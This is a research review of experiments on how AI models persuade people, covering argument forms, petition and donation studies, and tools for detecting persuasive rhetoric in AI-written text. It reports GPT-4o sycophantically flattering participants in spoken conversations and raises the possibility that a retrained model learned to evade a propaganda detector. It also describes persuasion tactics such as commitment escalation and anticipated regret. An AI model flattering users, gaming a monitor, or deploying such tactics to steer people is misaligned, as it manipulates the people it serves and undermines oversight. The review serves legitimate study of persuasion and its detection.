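The thesis concludes that only narrative arguments still had an effect at seven weeks, because only their change was statistically significant (p = 0.045). But the change for utilitarian arguments was almost as large (0.19, compared with 0.22 for narrative), and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.21. Even if none of the four types of argument had a lasting effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. By 18 weeks the narrative change was no longer significant.

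Sheen found no detectable difference between the groups' changes at seven weeks (p = 0.77). This result does not show that the effects of stories last longer. Straight after the chat, the "rational" arguments (utilitarian and deontological) had moved people by 0.55 points and the "intuitive" ones (emotional and narrative) by 0.58. People who described themselves as rational or intuitive decision-makers did not respond better to the matching kind of argument.

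Grouping emotional and narrative arguments together hides the widest gap in the table. Right after the chat, narratives were ahead of emotional appeals by about 0.3 standard deviations, just outside the margin of error. But this was the largest gap among six possible comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance, and it had almost disappeared by seven weeks.

It is also uncertain how much of the chatbot's effect lasted. After 18 weeks, the average attitude in the four AI groups combined had risen from 3.95 to 4.27, while the control group's had gone from 3.61 to 3.57. The AI groups' rise was statistically significant on its own, but they had not changed detectably more than the control group at seven or 18 weeks.

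The four kinds of argument may have had similar effects because they all contained the same argument by cause. In the thesis's samples, the utilitarian, deontological and emotional replies all say that legal sales would make kidneys easier to get. The sample narrative makes the same point through a story about Leila, a young woman who needs a kidney. A traveller offers to sell her one but has to leave because the sale would be illegal, and the chatbot then points out that a legal market would improve the chances of finding a match.

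Sheen's second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, suggests one way a story's effect might last. People who remembered the chat more vividly a week later had changed their attitudes slightly more (r = 0.12), while how accurately they remembered the argument had almost no correlation with attitude change (r = −0.01). But this chatbot appealed to party loyalties and did not tell stories. The correlation with vividness is also tiny, and changing their minds may have made people remember the chat more vividly.

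Research on stories written by people gives better evidence that their effects last. Readers absorbed in a story may not examine its arguments closely, which should make the effect fade sooner, but they may also keep thinking about the story afterwards, which should make it last longer. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments that compared a single story with a non-narrative message both immediately and later. Stories had more effect on attitudes and intentions at both times. They also had more effect on behaviour later, though this result comes from only seven comparisons. They had no advantage on beliefs at either time.

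### Ten months after the conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up of AI persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 they contacted the people who had discussed British policies with an AI, a debater or another human persuader. The 2,782 who replied answered the same attitude questions again, five to ten months after their conversations.

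AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The response rate was about the same for AI and human persuaders, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the lead.

The AI models all used the information prompt, so the follow-up can't show which strategy's effect lasts longest. Finding out would be hard, because about a seventh of the AI's original effect remained after ten months. If differences between strategies shrink at the same rate, the information prompt's 2.3-point lead over the basic prompt in the 2025 trial would fall to about 0.3 points over that time. Using the earlier illustrative figures, detecting that lead would take about 109,000 people for each prompt.

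Measuring attitudes beforehand would reduce this number, but probably only to tens of thousands. A strategy whose effect faded much more slowly than the others' would be easier to detect. With a few hundred people, as in the kidney experiment, even a fairly large lasting difference could go unnoticed.

### Persuading people to sign

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did right after talking with an AI model. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form. The control group talked with a model about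 a neutral topic, such as recycling, and then had the same chance to sign.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the conversations raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also raised the amount people were willing to give from their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, by an average of 8p. In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants and different prompts, signing rose by 19.7 points.

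The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies. These message-level correlations are imprecise. Treating the conditions as independent gives intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

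The information prompt had an advantage in changing attitudes but not in getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, it was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it produced the smallest increase in signing.

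Participants' reports of how much they had learned also predicted attitude change but not signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation across conditions was 0.87 with attitude change and −0.15 with signatures, and the second experiment gave almost identical figures. A developer who used these ratings to choose a prompt would have chosen well for changing attitudes but no better than chance for getting signatures.

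### Eight strategies for getting people to act

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each.

| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Use any of the other seven strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
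| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting that they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
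| Issue information | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The middle four strategies raised signing by about 19 points on average. With groups of this size, the difference between two strategies has a margin of error of around 4 points, so Mega's lead over implementation intentions could be due to chance. Its 7.5-point lead over issue information is much less likely to be.

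Several of these strategies use few of the argument forms compared in older research. Planning when to sign or making a pledge doesn't give people a reason to think the petition is right. Impact information comes closest to a single form, argument by cause, because it explains what one person's action would lead to. But it supports a different claim from issue information, which argues that the issue itself is important. The experiment therefore doesn't show that causal arguments produce more action than generalisations.

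Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different tasks. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition has little to learn from another statistic but may still need prompting to sign. Supporters' attitudes were already near the top of the seven-point scale, but an additional check suggested that this was not the only reason they failed to rise.

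The experiments also help to interpret the link that Chen, Kalla and Le found between calls to action and attitude change. That link could have arisen because models made the calls to people who already agreed. In the experiments, the researchers randomised the strategies, and asking people for plans and pledges produced more signatures than giving them facts about the issue. This is evidence that such requests help to produce action, but not that they change attitudes.

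Every strategy included an instruction to persuade the person to sign, so part of the overall effect may come simply from being asked by a conversational partner. Researchers could measure this by adding a group in which the model describes the petition neutrally and asks for a signature. Signing also took little effort and could be done immediately. The strategies could rank differently for something that takes more effort, such as attending a meeting a month later.

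### The older evidence on attitudes and actions

O'Keefe's review of 317 studies, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the messages with the largest effect on attitudes usually have the largest effect on behaviour too. The petition paper cites it among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, which is not the review's main finding.

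The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. O'Keefe found that intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. The petition experiments compared signing with support for the petition and the organisation, and did not report effects on intentions separately. People's stated likelihood of signing might have predicted signatures much better than their agreement with the petition.

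The strategies' aims also differed more than those of two versions of an ordinary message. Replacing an anecdote with a statistic changes the support for a claim, and a reader who finds the claim more believable may also be more willing to act on it. Asking for a pledge, however, can affect whether readers act without affecting what they believe. O'Keefe's result may therefore apply to choices between argument forms but not to the choice between informing people and organising them.

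Evidence on stories complicates this explanation. In the meta-analyses by Oschatz and Marker and by Zebregs and colleagues, how well stories persuaded people depended on the outcome measured. By contrast, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (2016) reports similar effects on beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.23, although the figure for behaviour comes from only five studies. On balance, attitudes remain a reasonable first guide to which of two messages will produce more action when both make the same request, but a poor one when one message is full of facts and the other asks for a commitment.

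### Donations to Save the Children

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The control group talked about a neutral topic.

AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for the canvassers. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

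The researchers told the AI to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because of the results of the petition experiments. The AI's success shows that this kind of information can work well for donations, so the petition results are not enough to conclude that facts don't move people to act. The researchers did not compare this strategy with any other, so we don't know whether a story about one child would have raised more.

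Participants also rated their partners on seven mechanisms that might lead to a donation, such as emotion, regret and making a plan, and they rated AI above the canvassers on all seven. The gap was largest for planning how to act, at 15.0 points out of 100. For impact information, the strategy in the prompt, it was 10.3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. If so, asking people what persuaded them is a poor way to identify which strategy worked.

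### Adding and removing emotion

Emotional arguments usually differ from unemotional ones in content as well as wording. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) tried to separate the two by having GPT-4o rewrite arguments with more or less emotion. They used 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, most of them from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, but one was more emotional. In a sample of the rewritten arguments, online workers rated the similarity in content 4.5 out of 5 on average.

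If a reader finds an emotional argument more convincing than a plain one, but finds the same plain one more convincing than a calmer version of the emotional argument, then emotion had made the argument more convincing. Chen and Eger did not ask readers to compare an argument directly with its own rewritten version, because the answer might reflect a general belief about whether emotion belongs in an argument. Hoeken had raised a similar problem with ratings of causal arguments.

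In more than half of cases, changing the emotion made no difference to which argument readers found more convincing. When it did make a difference, emotion helped more often than it hurt, especially in parliamentary debates. Eleven language models showed broadly the same pattern but predicted individual people's judgements poorly.

Chen and Eger's experiment carefully measured perceived quality, but it did not measure belief. Emotion had no special advantage in the experiments that did measure persuasion. In the kidney study, emotional arguments produced the smallest immediate change, and in the petition study, emotional activation ranked somewhere in the middle for signatures. Neither study kept the content constant, which Chen and Eger tried to do, so repeating their experiment and measuring beliefs would be a better test.

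### Explanations that make people follow advice

In research on AI advice, a "narrative" explanation often means a few sentences of ordinary prose, not a story. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people make better decisions. Each of the 320 participants made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was sometimes wrong, and a table of facts about the person. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

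None of the explanations measurably affected people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive one had no clear effect. Further analysis suggested that people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which would explain why their accuracy did not detectably change.

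The explanations used the same facts about the student or worker that participants could already see. Putting those facts into prose seems to have been enough to make people follow the AI more, and stronger language had no detectable further effect. But with only 80 people for each type of explanation, the experiment could have missed modest differences between the three styles.

### Flattery in spoken conversations

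In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 British participants to a control group or to a spoken conversation with one of three versions of GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. One version took the position that it had not gone far enough, another that it had gone too far, and the third was not told which side to take. None of the versions was told to persuade. Participants in the control group recorded their own views.

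On a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), the first version moved opinions down by 0.96 points relative to the control group. The second moved them up by 0.38, and the third moved them down by 0.37, although it had not been assigned a side. Participants rated all three as about equally persuasive, so the difference in rated persuasiveness (ΔQ) between the first two was close to zero, even though the first moved opinions more than twice as far as the second.

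The two versions also argued differently. The one that moved opinions further introduced evidence in 98 per cent of conversations, compared with 88 per cent for the other. It was less likely to soften its claims or change the subject. When participants disagreed with it, it addressed their reasons 83 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent for the other. These differences might explain its greater effect, but it may also have had better arguments available or a more receptive audience for its position.

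Frantzi and colleagues also had another model label conversations as sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the participant's opinion and avoided any real challenge. Flattery counted, as did disagreement so mild that it left the opinion unchallenged. People in sycophantic conversations felt more positive, thought the model agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not change detectably more or less than other participants' did.

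This comparison is weaker than the one between the three versions, because the researchers did not randomise sycophancy and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. The estimated association with opinion was −0.05 points, with an interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, so the association could have been as large as the effect of the version that argued feminism had gone too far. The study is better evidence that sycophancy makes a conversation seem persuasive than that it has no effect on opinions.

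## Detecting persuasive reliance in AI-written text

Persuasive reliance is the degree to which a text's effect on belief depends on its form rather than on the support its evidence gives. To detect it, a researcher has to identify the form and find out how readers' beliefs differ when the form changes. Software can identify an analogy or an emotional appeal from the text alone, but readers might have believed the claim just as much after reading the same evidence in a plain list.

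### Labelling techniques and argument schemes

Many detectors use a list of persuasion techniques from SemEval, a series of competitions for language-analysis software. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports that the list grew from 18 techniques in 2020 to 23 in 2023. The 23 fall into six groups: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls, and manipulative wording. These detectors learn from news articles in which people have marked the techniques.

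Most of the common techniques concern wording and insults rather than reasoning. According to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024), loaded language makes up 22 per cent of the examples in the training data, and name-calling makes up 16 per cent. Appeals to authority make up 3 per cent, and causal oversimplification, which treats one cause as the whole explanation, makes up 2 per cent. The list of techniques does not include ordinary analogies or generalisations.

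A text can use these techniques and still be true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 SemEval techniques with 48 strategies found in misinformation and finds at least a partial counterpart for 20 of the 23. But it notes that the SemEval list describes rhetoric in news, which need not be false, whereas misinformation often also degrades or fakes the evidence.

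Other researchers label arguments by scheme, a common pattern of reasoning with typical premises and a typical conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued about 60 schemes, including arguments from analogy, from correlation to cause and from expert opinion. Each scheme has critical questions about the points where that kind of argument tends to fail. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents' reasoning, includes two questions for analogies: whether the cases are similar in the respects that matter, and whether there is a counter-analogy. For arguments from correlation to cause, it includes the question of whether the correlation is real.

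The following invented paragraph, of a kind that a language model might write, contains all three of the argument forms that Hoeken compared:

> Marston should make its buses free. Fenwick, a market town of similar size, did so in 2022, and takings in its shops rose by 9 per cent. Of 31 towns that have tried free buses, 24 had more visitors in their centres a year later. Fares keep people at home, so scrapping them will bring shoppers back to Marston's dying high street.

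| Evidence | Argument form | Critical questions | SemEval technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick's takings rose | Analogy | Does Fenwick resemble Marston in other ways that matter, such as parking? Did free buses fail in a similar town? | None |
| 24 of 31 towns had more visitors | Generalisation | Are the 31 towns typical? Did towns that kept their fares do just as well? | None |
| Fares keep people at home | Cause | Is cost really what keeps people away? Would the council cut routes to pay for free travel? | Possibly causal oversimplification, and loaded language ("dying") |

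The technique labels apply only to the last sentence, even though the analogy with Fenwick could be the worst of the three arguments. The scheme labels cover all three but don't show whether any is good. Judging that requires answers to the critical questions, and the paragraph contains hardly any. *TRACE* scores an argument partly by the share of applicable questions answered in the text. A low score is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the argument is bad, because the missing answers could all be favourable.

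Programs can write such questions fairly well. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to write three critical questions about each of 34 passages from political debates. One small language model drafted eight questions and another chose the best three. In the final assessment, which included human judges, 67.6 per cent of the questions were useful, meaning that they could challenge an argument in the passage. The competition supplied the schemes for each passage, so the result doesn't show that the models could identify them on their own.

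*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. The system adds premises that the writer left unstated, which made up about 41 per cent of all premises in a collection of 3,175 arguments. For the Marston paragraph, one such premise would be that what worked in Fenwick will work in Marston. Adding it makes the argument logically valid and shows the reader what the analogy depends on, but the premise is as doubtful as the original inference.

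### The Persuaficial benchmark

Software that recognises persuasion in human writing may miss it in AI writing. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. They started with human texts from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and the ChangeMyView forum that annotators had labelled as persuasive. Four models then rewrote each text, sometimes only paraphrasing it and sometimes making the persuasion stronger or subtler. The models also wrote some texts freely from a short factual summary.

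The same four models then served as detectors, labelling texts as persuasive or not. Modzelewski and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are persuasive) and recall (the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both measures are high. The table shows the average change in F1 for English texts, relative to the human originals, and the scores of one detector, GPT-4.1 Mini, on the news texts.

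| Version | Average change in F1 | GPT-4.1 Mini on news |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | – | 0.74 |
| AI paraphrase | −0.67% | 0.70 |
| AI, stronger persuasion | +5.33% | 0.81 |
| AI, written freely | +9.75% | 0.90 |
| AI, subtler persuasion | −20.42% | 0.40 |

Persuasion was easier to detect in text the models wrote freely than in human text, but much harder to detect when the models made it subtle. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. These results are averages, and individual detectors differed widely. On subtle versions of the news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell by 46 per cent, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by only 14 per cent.

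The non-persuasive texts were human-written in every test, so a lower F1 means the detector missed more of the persuasive ones. For example, if GPT-4.1 Mini wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the non-persuasive texts, its F1 scores would mean it caught about 70 per cent of the persuasive texts written by humans, 97 per cent of those written freely by AI and 30 per cent of the subtle AI ones.

With this design, a detector could also have done well on AI versions by recognising AI writing instead of persuasion. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the paraphrases were AI-written too and the detectors did no better on them than on the human originals.

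An F1 of 0.7 is only slightly better than the score from labelling every text persuasive. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so doing that would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. On the human texts from ChangeMyView, the four detectors did no better than this, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. Nearly everyone who replies on that forum is trying to change someone's mind, so it is unclear what would count as a non-persuasive reply.

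Subtle versions might also be harder to detect because they contain less persuasion. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English AI texts for Modzelewski and colleagues, and in nearly 98 per cent of cases they agreed that the text was persuasive and followed its instruction. But nobody measured whether the subtle versions changed readers' beliefs as much as the originals. All four models are also well behind those of late 2026, which may be better at both hiding and detecting persuasion.

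### Reducing rhetoric in model output

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, tried both to detect persuasive rhetoric in a model's writing and to remove it. They trained one detector to classify articles as propaganda or not, and another to identify six SemEval techniques sentence by sentence. These were name-calling, loaded language, doubt, appeals to fear, exaggeration or minimisation, and flag-waving, which plays on national or group feeling. They dropped doubt from the analysis because the detector's labels for it matched human annotators' labels poorly.

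Three models then wrote articles on claims taken from the news, some as propaganda and some as ordinary articles.

| Model | Propaganda articles flagged | Ordinary articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving in their propaganda than human propagandists did. GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear as the human propagandists, and Llama 3.1 used about a third as much name-calling as they did.

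Telling GPT-4o to be factual and refuse to write propaganda made no difference, as the detector still flagged 99 per cent of its articles. Further training worked much better. Jose and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 pairs of articles on the same claim, one written as propaganda and one not, and trained it to prefer the non-propaganda version. The most effective of three training methods cut the share of its articles flagged as propaganda from 77 to 10 per cent, and the average number of techniques per article from 24.1 to 1.8.

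The detector helped choose the training articles, so the model could have learned to evade the detector without writing less propaganda. A human check makes this less likely. Two annotators read 50 of the new articles without knowing which model had written them. One judged 49 of the articles not to be propaganda, and the other judged the same of all 50.

Jose and colleagues measured the retrained model's rhetoric but not its effect on people's beliefs, so it isn't known whether the model persuades people less. The most persuasive strategy in the 2025 trial was to tell models to give facts, studies and expert opinions, none of which is among the six techniques. A model could therefore pass this test and still be highly persuasive. Whether that is a problem depends on how well the model's facts support its claims, which the detectors don't assess.

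### False alarms

Good arguments use many of the same forms as bad ones. A doctor who cites a medical body's advice is appealing to authority, and a warning about a real flood is likely to cause fear. Jose and colleagues give several examples of their detector flagging words regardless of context. It labeled a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language, and a message about "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. When a reporter quotes someone's insult, the detector may count it as the reporter's own name-calling.

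When propaganda is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged articles are not propaganda. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles are propaganda and that a detector performs as it did on Mistral's articles. It would catch nearly all 50, but it would also flag 24.5 per cent of the other 950, or about 233. Only about one in six flagged articles would be propaganda. The true rate of false alarms may be lower than 24.5 per cent, since some of Mistral's "ordinary" articles may have contained propaganda.

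Labelling exact techniques is harder still. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool with a classifier for all 23 SemEval techniques. The classifier's F1 is 0.24 when each technique counts equally and 0.42 when common techniques count for more. Because it is often wrong, it is sensible that the tool only highlights the sentences flagged by the classifier and lets the user adjust the confidence threshold. People find the task difficult too. In an earlier set of labelled news articles, annotators working separately agreed only weakly on which phrases used which technique, and agreed better after discussing their labels with a third person.

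Argument schemes avoid part of this problem because a scheme label identifies the type of argument without judging it. Labelling the Fenwick example as an analogy only shows a reader which questions to ask about it. A technique label such as causal oversimplification implies that the argument is bad, so the program needs information about high streets as well as about language to apply it.

### What the tools find in AI text

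AI-written essays use some kinds of evidence more often than human essays do. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a small version of GPT-4o, and about half of those let it write much of the essay. These essays used statistics and expert opinion more often than essays written without AI, which relied more on personal experience. The AI-written essays also contained about half as many pronouns.

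Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of person who has a model write their essay. Another limitation is that GPT-4o assigned the labels. Still, readers in Bai and colleagues' experiments had a similar impression of AI messages.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) compares how people and four models introduce research articles, using a standard list of the steps in such introductions. Human authors pick some of the steps, while the models include most of them and arrange them in fewer ways. Someone who knew these differences could tell AI introductions from human ones with 90 per cent accuracy. The structure is therefore a useful sign that AI wrote a text, but not that the text relies on persuasion.

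AI arguments also contain fallacies, though apparently no more than human ones. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Talk2AI project, in which 770 Italians talked with a model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. A classifier found fallacies in 14.5 per cent of the models' turns and 17 per cent of the participants' turns. The models' fallacies were mostly of a few types, such as irrelevant points and false claims about causes, while the participants' were more varied.

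These rates depend heavily on the method. The researchers used one model to translate the conversations into English, then a classifier to give each turn a probability for each of 13 fallacies. They counted a fallacy only when its probability was above a threshold, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the type. Different thresholds would give different rates, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the figure of one in six. The classifier also can't be certain about causal claims, because a sentence about what causes anxiety can look the same whether or not it is true.

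Machine-written replies also differ from human ones that have changed someone's view. Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers to look for nine social purposes in ChangeMyView replies, such as sharing knowledge or expressing trust. Human replies that had changed a view had 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that hadn't, and 58 per cent higher odds of expressing similarity, meaning shared interests or outlook. Compared with the successful human replies, those from the three older models they tested had 47 per cent lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39 per cent lower odds of expressing similarity. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective".

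This seems to conflict with the essays full of statistics, perhaps because the studies made different comparisons. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI text with ordinary people's essays, whereas Dönmez and Falenska compared it with some of the best replies on a debating forum. A model may well use more evidence than the average writer but less than a good debater. The models and tasks also differed, and "knowledge" in the forum study includes any exchange of information.

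### Predicting belief change from evidence and form

One way to look for reliance is to predict how much a text will change beliefs from the strength of its evidence, and then check whether information about its form improves the prediction. The two predictions would be:

evidence only: belief change = a + b × evidence

evidence and form: belief change = a + b × evidence + c × form

If the form of a text makes no difference once the evidence is known, c should be about zero and the second equation should predict new cases no better than the first.

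Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, take a similar approach to more than 3,000 ChangeMyView discussions, all between people. They gave part of each discussion to two versions of the language model Llama 3 and asked how likely the original poster was to acknowledge a change of view. Adding labels for ten strategies markedly improved the prediction. In the best model, a positive coefficient for a strategy means that replies using it were more likely to succeed.

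| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not clear) |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 (not clear) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

Freeborn and colleagues conclude that in public argument, building a relationship matters as much as evidence. They use a Bayesian theory of belief to suggest that an attack on someone's reasoning may involve background beliefs the two sides don't share, while a concession may bring those beliefs closer. But they did not calculate how much the evidence in each discussion should have changed a Bayesian's beliefs. They started from Llama's forecast, which could already reflect a reply's tone and tactics as well as its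 evidence.

Llama's forecasts were also poor. Even after adjustment, they were slightly less accurate than giving every discussion the same average chance of success. Strategy labels could improve such forecasts just by capturing something about the arguments that Llama had missed. No one assigned the strategies at random, so people may have conceded more to reasonable opponents and given more evidence to stubborn ones. One label also covers analogies, statistics and logic together, so the study can't compare argument forms.

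A better test would need a separate measure of the evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) shows how this can work in simulated court cases, where each piece of evidence has a known strength. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that the evidence justifies:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of first item × strength of second item

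If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and two independent pieces of evidence favour guilt by factors of 3 and 2, the odds of guilt become 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 per cent. Their order does not change the result. So if a juror ends up surer of guilt when the stronger piece comes first, the extra confidence comes from the order of presentation.

Evidence about buses or elections has no agreed strength, so researchers would have to rely on ratings. Errors in those ratings can make the form of an argument seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose strong evidence moves readers by 10 points and weak evidence by 2, whatever the form. Statistics appear in 80 of 100 texts with strong evidence and 20 of 100 texts with weak evidence, and raters judge the strength correctly 80 per cent of the time.

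Suppose raters judge the evidence in 100 texts to be strong. Of the 68 texts that use statistics, 64 actually have strong evidence, and the 68 move readers by 9.5 points on average. Of the 32 that don't use statistics, only 16 have strong evidence, and the 32 move readers by 6 points on average. Statistics therefore seem to add 3.5 points, but in this example the whole difference comes from the strength of the evidence. Finding that a form of argument predicts belief change can suggest that the form is worth studying, but it can't show that a text relies on it to persuade.

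### Rewriting the text with the same evidence

Researchers could test reliance directly by rewriting a text in another form with the same evidence, randomly assigning readers to the original or the rewrite, and measuring their beliefs. No published study appears to have done this with AI-written text, but the design follows from the experiments on argument forms. In the terms used by Marusich and colleagues, the rewrite would keep the text's content and change its structure and style.

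Argument forms are hard to compare because they normally use different evidence. An analogy with Fenwick needs one town, and the generalisation needs 31. If the rewrite left out the other 30 towns, any difference in belief could be due to the missing evidence, so each version should contain the same facts. One version could present Fenwick as the model for Marston and mention the other towns briefly. Another could start with the 31 towns and mention Fenwick as one of them. A third could list the facts in neutral language as a baseline.

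People would then have to check that nothing important had changed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports such a check on 320 pairs, each containing a research proposal and a version rewritten to test whether style affects the scores that models give. Human judges found that 93.1 per cent of the pairs kept the same scientific substance. Even at that rate, about two texts in a test of 30 would have altered content, and the researchers should find and replace them. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also presents the same belief with different grammar, certainty and tone, but it tests the responses of models rather than people.

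If the original persuades more than the plain list, it may simply be clearer, and helping readers understand good evidence is not a fault. To distinguish clarity from reliance, researchers can also weaken the evidence. In a weak version of the Marston text, Fenwick could become a distant city, and 24 of 31 towns could become 3 of 4. The table gives invented results, in points of belief above a control group that read about something else.

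| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 8 | 7 |
| Plain list | 5 | 1 |

With strong evidence, the original text has an effect of 8 points and the plain list has an effect of 5, so the form adds 3 points. With weak evidence, the plain list's effect falls to 1 point, while the original's falls only to 7. This is suspicious because a form that only made the evidence clearer should have made its weakness clearer too. If the original's effect had fallen to 1 or 2 points, clarity would be the better explanation.

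Older experiments cover part of this comparison. In letters to residents of Nijmegen and Arnhem, Hornikx kept the form the same but replaced a similar city with a dissimilar one, and found no detectable loss of persuasion. This corresponds to the top row of the table. Without the bottom row, we can't tell whether the letter's form hid the difference or these readers would have ignored it in a plain list too.

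The full test needs many readers. In the table, weakening the evidence costs 1 point in the original form and 4 in the plain list, a difference of 3. With the same illustrative spread of answers as before, 25 points, the number of people needed for each of the four versions is:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 2,180

The formula starts with 4 instead of 2 because the comparison involves four averages. Measuring beliefs beforehand could reduce the number to about 780 people in each group, or 3,100 for the whole table, plus a control group.

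Given the effort it takes, the test makes more sense for evaluating a model or a prompt than a single text. Researchers could randomly sample a few dozen texts that a model writes from one prompt, rewrite each one, and divide the readers among them. They could also run a technique detector on the same texts to see whether the ones it flags are the ones that stay persuasive without good evidence.
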